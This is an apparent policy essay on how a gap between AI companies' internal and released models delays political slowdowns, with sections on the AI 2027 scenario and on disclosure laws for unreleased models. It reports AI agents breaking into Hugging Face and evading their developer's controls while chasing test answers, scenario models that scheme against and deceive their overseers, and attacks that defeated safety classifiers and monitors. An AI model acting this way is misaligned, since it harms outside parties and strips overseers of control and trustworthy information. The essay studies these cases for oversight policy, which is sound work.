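US officials have already held back AI models without waiting for the public to demand it. In June, they used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was already on public sale at the time.

Officials stepped in earlier with OpenAI. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science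 and technology, which were concerned about how the model could be misused.

Fortune (2026) also reports that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay the full launch and divide access into restricted tiers. Officials therefore reacted before the public could use the model, and three months before AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls recorded widespread alarm. This doesn't fit the older finding that government activity peaks with or just after public concern, although the restrictions on both companies followed the heavily publicised announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

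Neither restriction, as reported, limited the companies' own use of the models. Seventeen days after Altman's message to staff, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Restricting which customers could use GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the break-in.

The next table separates the effects of the main steps and proposals of 2026.

| Step or proposal | Who was behind it | Effect on release | Effect on development |
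|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Suspended access for several weeks | None reported |
| Staggered launch of GPT-5.6, June | US government | Delayed the full launch | None reported |
| Halt to the research model in the Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI | None, since the model was never for sale | Ended its training and use, and delayed frontier training runs |
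| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Company staff | None | None yet, as it asks for tools to use later |
| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's launch, September | OpenAI | Stopped the planned launch | None reported |
| Local ballot measures, November | Voters | None directly | Could slow the growth of computing power |
| Amodei's plan, November | Anthropic's chief executive | Could delay models that fail tests | Would allow blocked training runs and require a wait between generations |

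The government's two interventions limited only the release of models, so they lengthened the release lag. If people become alarmed about a new kind of AI only after encountering it, such limits may postpone the backlash while development continues. They help protect the public from misuse of the models, as intended, but they are not a slowdown of AI development.

The steps that did slow development came from the companies. They include OpenAI's halt in July and Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These decisions show that insiders can slow work within days of seeing a problem. But each company acted alone and could reverse its decision alone, and competition discourages long delays.

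A more durable slowdown requires government action, and members of Congress answer to voters. The rival account therefore explains how a slowdown could start without the public, but a slowdown that all companies must follow still depends on the public.

Insiders may also choose to restrict access to their models. According to Mills, some people favor keeping frontier models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through particular products for business, science and mathematics. That would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but companies could still use the models to build stronger ones, and even fewer outsiders would be able to see how far the companies had progressed.

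## How a visibility gap shifts the date of a brake

If companies keep their best models in-house, as some of their staff would prefer, opposition that depends on seeing those models will come late (the argument's fourth premise). Simple arithmetic can give a rough idea of how late, and which part of the delay matters most. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how capable AI must become before a country demands a slowdown.

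### A threshold that people have to see

Suppose that frontier capability doubles every D months, and that the public always gets what the companies had L months earlier. Suppose also that people demand a slowdown as soon as the capability they can see reaches a certain level, θ (the Greek letter theta). Events then unfold as follows:

1. An internal system reaches θ. Outsiders can't see it, so they don't react.
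2. After the release lag of L months, a public product reaches θ and the trigger fires. By then the frontier has grown by the familiar factor of 2^(L/D).
3. Politicians, regulators or executives need another R months, the response time, to put a rule or decision into effect. AI keeps improving in the meantime.

When the brake takes hold, frontier capability therefore stands at

θ × 2^((L+R)/D)

With a release lag of 4 months, a response time of 6 months and METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the total delay of 10 months is about 2.8 doublings, so the brake takes hold when the frontier is at about 6.9θ. With no release lag, it would take hold at about 3.2θ. If θ were a time horizon of one 40-hour working week, internal systems would have a time horizon of about seven working weeks when the brake took hold, compared with about three if there were no release lag.

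The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Frontier at the brake, 4-month lag | Frontier at the brake, no lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7θ | 1.8θ |
| 3.6 months | 6.9θ | 3.2θ |
| 1.8 months | 47θ | 10θ |

A diluted product adds to the delay. If the public version is only half as capable as the internal system, frontier capability has to double once more before the public sees θ. That adds 3.6 months, and the brake takes hold at about 13.7θ. This applies only if the dilution affects the abilities people react to. Claude Fable's safeguards, for example, would delay alarm about hacking but not about office jobs.

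Response time matters more than release lag in this example because it is longer, though a month of either has the same effect. Halving the response time would bring the brake forward to 3.8θ, compared with 4.7θ for halving the lag.

A government may also take longer than six months to respond. The European Commission had still not opened a formal case over the Hugging Face breach after more than four months. If the response took 18 months, the brake would take hold at 32θ without a lag and 69θ with one. The lag would be a small part of the total delay but would still more than double the capability of existing systems when the brake takes hold.

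### When the brake is a matter of chance

A fixed threshold makes the timing of a political response too predictable, because a country might slow AI development before the public sees anything alarming, or do nothing for years afterwards. It is more realistic to give the brake a chance of arriving each month that rises once people can see θ.

Suppose the chance is 2% a month before people see it and 10% a month after. If they see it immediately, the chance of a brake within a year is

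1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

If they see it four months late, the chance is

1 − 0.98^4 × 0.9^8 ≈ 60%

The visibility gap moves the date by which a brake is more likely than not from about 6.6 to about 9.8 months after the internal system reaches θ. This shift of 3.2 months is slightly shorter than the lag because a brake could also come during the hidden months. At the current doubling time, the frontier becomes 1.9 times as capable over those 3.2 months.

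The lag matters more when less time is available. It lowers the chance of a brake from 47% to 25% over six months, but only from 92% to 89% over two years. Someone who expects a crisis within months of θ therefore can't ignore a four-month lag, though it makes little difference if AI takes decades to become dangerous.

The same arithmetic helps weigh the objection that employees and officials can act without the public. If they raised the chance of a brake during the hidden months from 2% to 6%, the chance within a year would be 66%. The lag would then reduce that chance by about 5 percentage points instead of 12. Insiders could make up for more than half of the lost chance if they were willing to slow development itself and not only the release of models.

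### The same delays in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a future in which hidden progress delays the public's reaction. The scenario follows, month by month, a fictional company called OpenBrain that leads the race to build AI. It was published on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026. By January 2027 it has a stronger model, Agent-2, but keeps it in-house. The company cites the danger, although it also wants to focus on using the model for research. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, according to a footnote. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better and faster than any human.

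| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's best internal system | Its best public system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| March | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| June | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
| August | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 times |
| September | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

The public gets Agent-3-mini in July, four months after OpenBrain built Agent-3. The mini version is weaker and costs a tenth as much. OpenBrain releases it because competitors have brought out systems almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. These competitors also lobby for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the company has the President's support.

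In this story, the public release of Agent-3-mini, which outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee, makes AI unpopular but does not lead to a brake. 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance but continues the race against China.

The political crisis comes in October. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4, which has existed since September, is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times, and the public learns of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders call for a pause. Allied governments are furious that they have seen only obsolete models. Britain's agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, for example, covered only deployment outside the company.

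The US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the story then splits in two. In the ending the authors found most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and December is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future. In the other ending, public pressure and fear of Agent-4 lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent system. Even after this slowdown, the new system lets research run 20 times as fast as humans could manage alone.

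In this scenario, officials' inaction delays a slowdown more than the release lag does. Senior officials see Agent-2 in February, and AI rises from fifth to second place among the administration's priorities, but the President only tightens security. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, likewise has the US government waking up in early 2027. For about eight months after that, officials could slow OpenBrain but don't. They come close only after the leak, so *AI 2027* evidently treats public knowledge as important.

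The response, by contrast, takes only weeks. The committee can vote that soon after the leak because it doesn't need Congress, which AI 2027 describes as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. If the response took six months, as in the illustration above, the brake would arrive in April 2028, four months too late. If the public had instead learned about Agent-3 in March 2027, a six-month response would have ended in September, just as Agent-4 appeared.

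All this is the judgement of a few forecasters, so it can illustrate the argument but not confirm it. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, considers major government intervention unlikely before a company has automated research engineering (*About Us*). The US government's limits on model releases in June 2026 already count against this view, although they didn't restrict research.

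### Forecasts that set politics aside

The scenario includes a political response, but the numerical forecasts behind it do not. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when AI will outperform the best programmers at a leading company. They assume no pandemic, no nuclear war and "no government or self-imposed slowdown". According to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, they forecast when a company will develop such a system internally, so the forecast does not include the release lag either.

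The forecasters did not always make this condition clear. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts are conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". They conceded that their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for other kinds of slowdown, while some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. They edited the materials to fix this, so the wording in *Timelines Forecast* may be newer than the scenario. The much shorter forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published in November, also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

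Forecasting this way makes sense because political reactions are hard to predict, and a date that combined them with technical progress would be hard to interpret or check. But these dates describe what would happen if nobody applied a brake, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for politics separately.

In the probability model above, suppose AI could technically reach some milestone 12 months after internal systems reach θ. If people see θ immediately, the chance that no brake comes before the milestone is 28%. If they see it four months late, the chance is 40%. Hidden progress therefore makes a purely technical forecast more likely to be right.

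FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the 2025 estimates, expected AI to take longer partly because of government intervention. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that one of Lifland's models gave a median date of 2028, which Lifland moved to 2030 to allow for factors outside the models. But Lifland has since explained that these were mainly unknown limitations of the model. The published figures therefore don't show how much of any forecaster's delay comes from politics.

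The group's newer model can at least represent a brake. It simulates the leading company's training run, so a user can cut the supply of computing power and see how much progress slows. But the user has to choose the date of the cut. To predict that date, the model would need an equation that links what people can see to the chance of a cut, and nobody has the data to estimate one.

Public attention is also what the scenario has predicted least accurately. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. But in August 2026 they called public salience (how prominent AI is in people's minds) their "biggest predictive error", because the survey they used to track it had shown no increase.

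They suspect that they chose a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, because Navigator Research's polling also showed AI rising as a policy priority. The error is still a reason to be cautious about any forecast in which better AI quickly produces more public concern. If concern grows more slowly than expected, θ is higher than forecasters think, and the brake comes later even without secrecy.

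### Gradual and sudden exposure

So far the lag has been constant. A constant lag hides the level of AI capability but not its speed, because the public sees the same rate of improvement a few months late. If the lag is growing, the public also underestimates the speed. When the lag grows by g months every month, capability appears to double every

D / (1 − g) months

Suppose the lag grows from two months to five over six months, so g is 0.5. The public then sees only three months of progress in six, and capability appears to double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. If the company releases its newest model at that point, public capability jumps by a factor of 2.6 in a day.

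Such a jump might not delay a brake overall, because people may react more strongly to a shock than to steady improvement. *AI 2027* suggests one reason in a footnote, which is that the range of ideas people take seriously shifts just fast enough to stay a little ahead of the technology. If people get used to each new model in this way, θ keeps rising and visible capability may never reach it. A sudden revelation gives them no time to adjust. Pew's polling, with its single jump in 2023, fits this account fairly well.

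Secrecy can itself cause anger. In *AI 2027*, the allied governments object both to the danger and to not being told about it. The newspaper story is about a company hiding a system it may not control, which is more alarming than news of a product launch.

In the probability model, a stronger reaction could make up for a four-month lag. The monthly chance of a brake after exposure would have to be about 14% instead of 10% to keep the chance within a year at 72%. A dramatic leak could plausibly cause that small an increase, but the brake would still tend to come later in the year, when AI was more capable. In the threshold model, the response time would have to fall from six months to two to offset the same lag.

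There are also reasons to doubt that exposure would be sudden or helpful. In *AI 2027*, exposure depends on a whistleblower, but OpenBrain has already sidelined or fired employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they would talk. The company has also had months to win over the President. In the ending without a slowdown, Agent-5, the next system, eventually deceives the committee itself by hiding any evidence that might lead its members to intervene, so the visibility gap then affects insiders too.

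The closest real example is the leak about Claude Mythos Preview, after which officials reacted quickly but the polls barely moved. This suggests that a sudden revelation can make people who already follow AI closely respond faster. It offers less support for the idea that a shock would win over voters. However, Mythos came with a plan for fixing the software flaws it had found, and a leaked memo about a model that deceives its makers would be less reassuring.

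### Reactions to harm

People may respond to what AI does to them and care little about what it can do. In that case there is no single capability threshold, and the release lag could matter more or less than the model suggests.

The delay would be longer if lost jobs were what prompted the slowdown, because employers need time to reorganise their work around a model after its release. In *AI 2027*, officials take some comfort in May 2027 from the fact that OpenBrain has not released Agent-2, so the model can't yet have caused job losses. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year.

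Suppose employers take a year to adapt. With the four-month release lag and six-month response time, the brake takes hold 22 months after an internal system reaches θ. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would by then be at about 69θ. Releasing every model on the day it was ready would lower this to 32θ, still far above the level that eventually alarmed people.

Accidents can make the delay much shorter, since an internal system may harm outsiders before any customer has used it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made its admission ten days after the break-in began, and the release lag did not affect the timing.

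The lag is also irrelevant to people who object to data centres because of their electricity bills. A model of the whole backlash would therefore need several triggers with different delays, and the earliest one to succeed would set the date of the brake. This weakens the fourth premise considerably, because hidden progress delays a brake only if the opposition that succeeds depends on seeing what AI can do.

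### When AI speeds up research

The illustrations also assume a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag hides more and more progress. In *AI 2027*, a one-month lag in January 2027 hides as much algorithmic progress as humans alone could make in three months. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of human-only progress every week, so a one-month lag hides about four years' worth.

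The effect on AI capability as a whole is smaller, because AI 2027 attributes only about half of normal progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which grows no faster than before. It estimates that in June, when algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as normal, overall progress is about five times as fast. It also says events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in its scenario. At a fifth of the speed, AI would have advanced much less between September and the leak, and a six-month response might be quick enough.

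Diminishing returns also limit the effect. In the paper's example, AI makes algorithmic research 100 times as fast. The cost of training a given model might then halve every few days, but only five or ten times before researchers ran out of improvements to find. Once progress levels off, a longer lag hides little additional capability.

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI already makes overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. The current doubling time of 3.6 months probably includes some of this speedup, so applying the 1.7 multiplier to it would count that part twice. Whether the doubling time will fall further is more important.

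Even a small fall in the doubling time could matter if there is a point after which a brake no longer works. Suppose that point is 8θ, three doublings above the level that alarms people. At 3.6 months per doubling, society has 10.8 months to see the danger and respond, so the brake in the main illustration, which takes ten months, arrives just in time. If the doubling time falls to three months, society has only nine months, and the brake arrives when the frontier is at about 10θ. Without the four-month lag, the brake would take six months and arrive with three months to spare. If the doubling time fell below two months, a six-month response would be too slow even if the public saw every model on the day it was finished.

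## What disclosure rules require about unreleased models

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to tell state officials about risks from models that only their own staff use. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and European Union rules may also cover such models. But companies give most of this information to officials in confidence, and none of these rules requires them to announce an unreleased model to the public.

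| Rule | What the company reports | When | To whom | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the company has another schedule | State officials | Nothing |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State officials | Anonymised yearly figures, from January 2027 |
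| New York | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State officials | Anonymised yearly figures, from January 2028 |
| California and New York | Transparency report on a new model | By the time outsiders can use it | Everyone | The report, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office | No duty to publish |
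| EU Code of Practice | Detailed report on a model | When the model goes on the market | European AI Office | A summary at most |

### California's SB 53

California's rules come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

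Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The framework describes only procedures, such as how the developer would check a powerful internal model, so readers can't tell from it whether the developer has such a model.

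Facts about a particular model become public when the developer deploys it. By then the developer must have published a transparency report with the model's release date, its intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

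SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use therefore doesn't count as deployment, but a limited release can. Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview for security work, not to evaluate the model, so it probably had to publish a report at that point. A company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't have to publish that report.

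Companies must also send summaries of risk assessments for internal models to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. They do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them by request. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not cover the summaries.

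The duty to report incidents applies to internal models too, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

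OpenAI may therefore have had nothing to report under SB 53 when its models broke into Hugging Face. No injuries were reported, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion. The best argument that OpenAI had to report the break-in is that the agents got around the company's own controls, which the hacking test was not meant to make them do. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for test answers, not trying to deceive the company. Legislators wrote SB 53 partly for unreleased models, but it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the best-known accident with one.

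SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses an internal model to write code would probably not qualify. The provisions also don't protect disclosures to journalists, so the employees who told Mills about their companies' unreleased models could not rely on them, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

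Under SB 53, a company may stay silent about an internal model, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of the cost of a large training run, and only the attorney general can sue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from an advocacy group, quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough" and objects that it provides no way to verify what companies report.

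### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Much of it matches SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. The most visible difference is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

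New York's officials also have more control over what they receive. A company needs their agreement to replace the quarterly schedule, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. New York's officials may share the summaries with other government bodies. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, they can also write rules that require further reporting, for example after an incident. Repeat violations can cost a company up to $3 million each.

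Large developers must register with the state every two years and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that the state must publish a list of registered developers. The public will therefore see which companies the law covers, but not which models they have. Kwon and Casper point out that the RAISE Act also lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers.

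The new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, is still very small. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Confidential summaries are of little use unless someone has the time and technical knowledge to question them. Narayan suggests sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use (2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). That would at least give more officials a chance to notice a problem.

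Illinois has gone further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act adds reporting on risks and, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which California officials must take largely on trust. But annual audits are slow compared with the technology, since capability grows about tenfold between them at the recent pace.

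U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, far more than either state's summaries contain. However, its ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody.

Companies have sometimes given federal testers access without such a law. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart examine non-public versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. A federal law could weaken the state rules. Wiley Rein notes that the Trump administration wants one national standard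 to replace the various state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The EU's rules and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out in detail how they can comply. The Code binds only the companies that have signed it, and the others must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

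As written, the Code is well suited to internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues note that it counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and requires protection against models that sabotage their developer's work or copy themselves out of its systems. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it, including to build, supervise or test other models. These reports could show regulators how much of a company's research its own AI was doing.

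Kwon and Casper observe that the detailed report is not due until a company places the model on the market. This timing is the weakness, because before then regulators mainly have the company's Safety and Security Framework (a high-level description of its procedures) and reports of any serious incidents. However, Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk. This notice could reveal a model's existence before release, but only if the Act covers the model.

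Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company is in dispute. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A company can argue that a model it has never sold is still in development, however much its staff use it. The provision that applies the Act to general-purpose models also mentions only those placed on the market.

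Kwon and Casper favour a broader reading, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo. The Act defines putting an AI system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use". One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that help courts interpret it) adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects a model to its code and lets staff rely on it would meet this description. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial development should not qualify.

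The broader reading is persuasive for a model that thousands of employees use every day, because it already does the work of a product. It is less persuasive for the research model in the Hugging Face breach, which few OpenAI staff used and which was being tested at the time. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore settle the question for the kind of case where the exemption is strongest.

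### Three gaps in the rules

In a January 2026 analysis, Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share. They trace these weaknesses to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that most of the danger comes with the sale.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a company's framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". OpenAI could reasonably have said that a research model with a handful of users was not in extensive use, yet that model did more damage outside the company than most products do. The ambiguity has a limited effect because the word appears only in the provision about reviewing safeguards, and the quarterly summaries cover internal use whether or not it is extensive.

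An assessment made at a single point in time can miss later gains in capability. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools through February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company owes no new disclosure if its own criteria classify each change as minor. Even without such gradual changes, a quarterly report is soon out of date, because frontier capability grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months at the recent doubling time. The EU's Code ties new assessments to changes in the model instead of the calendar, but the company still judges which changes are material.

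Officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, but a company could run a powerful internal system for years without the department knowing it existed. Officials will learn from New York's register that OpenAI develops frontier models, but they would not have learned from it about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. By contrast, American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people.

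Kwon and Casper also describe possible remedies. A law could apply to any system that does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to say when a system met them. A law could instead require a company to report once it has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

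They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. That could be a strong threat against a company that needs new products, but it would have little effect on one that planned to keep its best models in-house anyway.

### What companies could be required to say

The current laws leave the content of the reports mostly to the companies. Two groups of researchers have tried to specify it.

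Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about any model that does sensitive work inside an AI company, whether or not the public can also use it. On capabilities, the company would report the model's scores on a few tests of AI research skill, how the model relates to the public ones, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to unreleased models. These facts would reveal the most about the visibility gap, but they could also show competitors that a new model is coming or prompt them to speed up their own internal research. The proposal would therefore give regulators the sensitive details first, and give the public either summaries or the details after a short delay.

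Information about usage would include the kinds of task the model does, whether it runs unsupervised for minutes or for days, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. The authors acknowledge a risk they can't remove, which is that the public or regulators may object if a company discloses that its models work with little oversight. Such objections are a drawback of disclosure for the company, but they are also the main way disclosure could lead to a political slowdown.

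To disclose its safety measures, a company would describe how it monitors its models and whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring. Too much detail could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads the report, evade the safeguards. But outside scrutiny can improve them. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

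Under governance, the company would list the uses it prohibits, how many employees can access the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that details of access controls and staff vetting could guide a malicious employee, so they would put those details in a confidential annex.

Some of this information is already public for some models, which weakens the argument that companies can't disclose it. Anthropic, for instance, revealed that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had other reasons to announce the model, and a voluntary list would probably get the fullest answers from the developers with the least to hide.

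In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues focus on when a company should report. Their proposal covers any internal system that is riskier than every model the company has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or has had unusual training that makes its aims harder to check. The company would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that internal use is acceptably safe. If a new model undermined the existing case, the company would have 14 days to send regulators an updated one. Quarterly reports would remain as a backstop, to catch small changes that add up to a large one.

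The safety case would address three questions, about both the AI system and employees who might misuse it:

- **Means:** could they cause serious harm without anyone noticing?
- **Motive:** are they inclined to?
- **Opportunity:** would access controls and monitoring stop them?

Arguments about means will probably fail soonest, because models keep getting more capable. METR's conclusion that agents could not yet sustain a large rogue deployment was partly an argument of this kind.

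The proposal also requires the company to compare the risks of its internal model with those of publicly available AI. A regulator would learn from this roughly how far ahead the company's internal systems were, which existing laws do not require the company to state. The main weakness is that the company would still decide whether its old safety case had failed. An independent auditor, as in Illinois, could check that decision, though probably long after the 14 days had passed.

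### A model that stays internal for four months

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 June. The developer files its quarterly summaries on 31 March and 30 June. On 20 March, during ordinary work, the model deceives the company to get past its monitoring, and the company recognises this as a critical safety incident the same day.

| Date | What the law requires | Who finds out |
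|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | No state report | Only the company |
| 23 March | Incident report, after 72 hours | New York officials |
| 31 March | Summary of internal risk assessments | New York and California officials |
| 4 April | Incident report, after 15 days | California officials |
| 1 June | Transparency report and, for signatories of the EU's Code, a detailed model report | The public and the European AI Office |
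| January 2028 | Yearly reports on incidents | State lawmakers and governors, without the company's name |

The public learns about the model at its release, so the laws don't shorten the release lag for ordinary people. They also could not calculate the lag afterwards, because a transparency report has to give the release date but not the date when staff began using the model. They might hear about the incident seven months after the release, as one of several anonymous cases, unless the company chose to describe it in the system card.

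State officials learn more, and sooner, though the timing depends partly on luck. With quarterly filing, the first summary could arrive between a day and three months after internal deployment, or about six and a half weeks on average. It would cover the company's risk assessments but would not have to include test scores showing how much better the new model was. If the company accepted that the Act applied, the European Commission might learn of the model through an Article 52 notice before either state did.

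If the model in this example had instead broken into another company's systems and caused a few million dollars of damage, the states might have received no incident report. If the company had decided never to release the model, the public would have received no transparency report, and the AI Office might never have received a detailed one.

The proposal by Maheshwari and colleagues would give regulators a full safety case by 15 February, about six weeks before the first quarterly summary in this example. Charnock and colleagues would also have the company report test scores after a major internal update, with a general summary for the public. Voters could learn from that summary, months before the release, that the company had a much stronger model.

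## Whether disclosure would bring a slowdown forward

Disclosure rules affect AI development only through what people do with the information. The argument's fifth premise is that such rules would bring a political brake forward. For that to happen, five steps have to follow one another:

1. A company reports what its internal systems can do.
2. Somebody outside the company can read the report.
3. The reader believes it.
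4. It gets enough attention to matter politically.
5. An institution with power over AI development acts.

Disclosure can fail to bring a slowdown forward in several ways. A company may decide that the rule doesn't cover its newest model, or describe the model so vaguely that the report is useless. Officials may have to keep the report confidential. Readers may dismiss it as marketing, since AI companies have commercial reasons to call their models powerful. Quarterly reports soon stop being news. Officials who do pay attention may have no legal power to stop a training run, or may restrict only the model's release, as the US government did in June.

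If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Suppose that when disclosure works, people learn of a new capability after one month instead of four. With the same monthly chances of a brake as before (2% while the capability is hidden and 10% afterwards), this raises the chance of a brake within a year from 60% to 69%. If disclosure works only a third of the time, the average gain is about 3 percentage points.

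These numbers are only illustrative, but one weak step limits the whole chain. If readers believe only one report in five, the chain can't work more than 20% of the time, however detailed the reports are.

### The forecast update of November 2026

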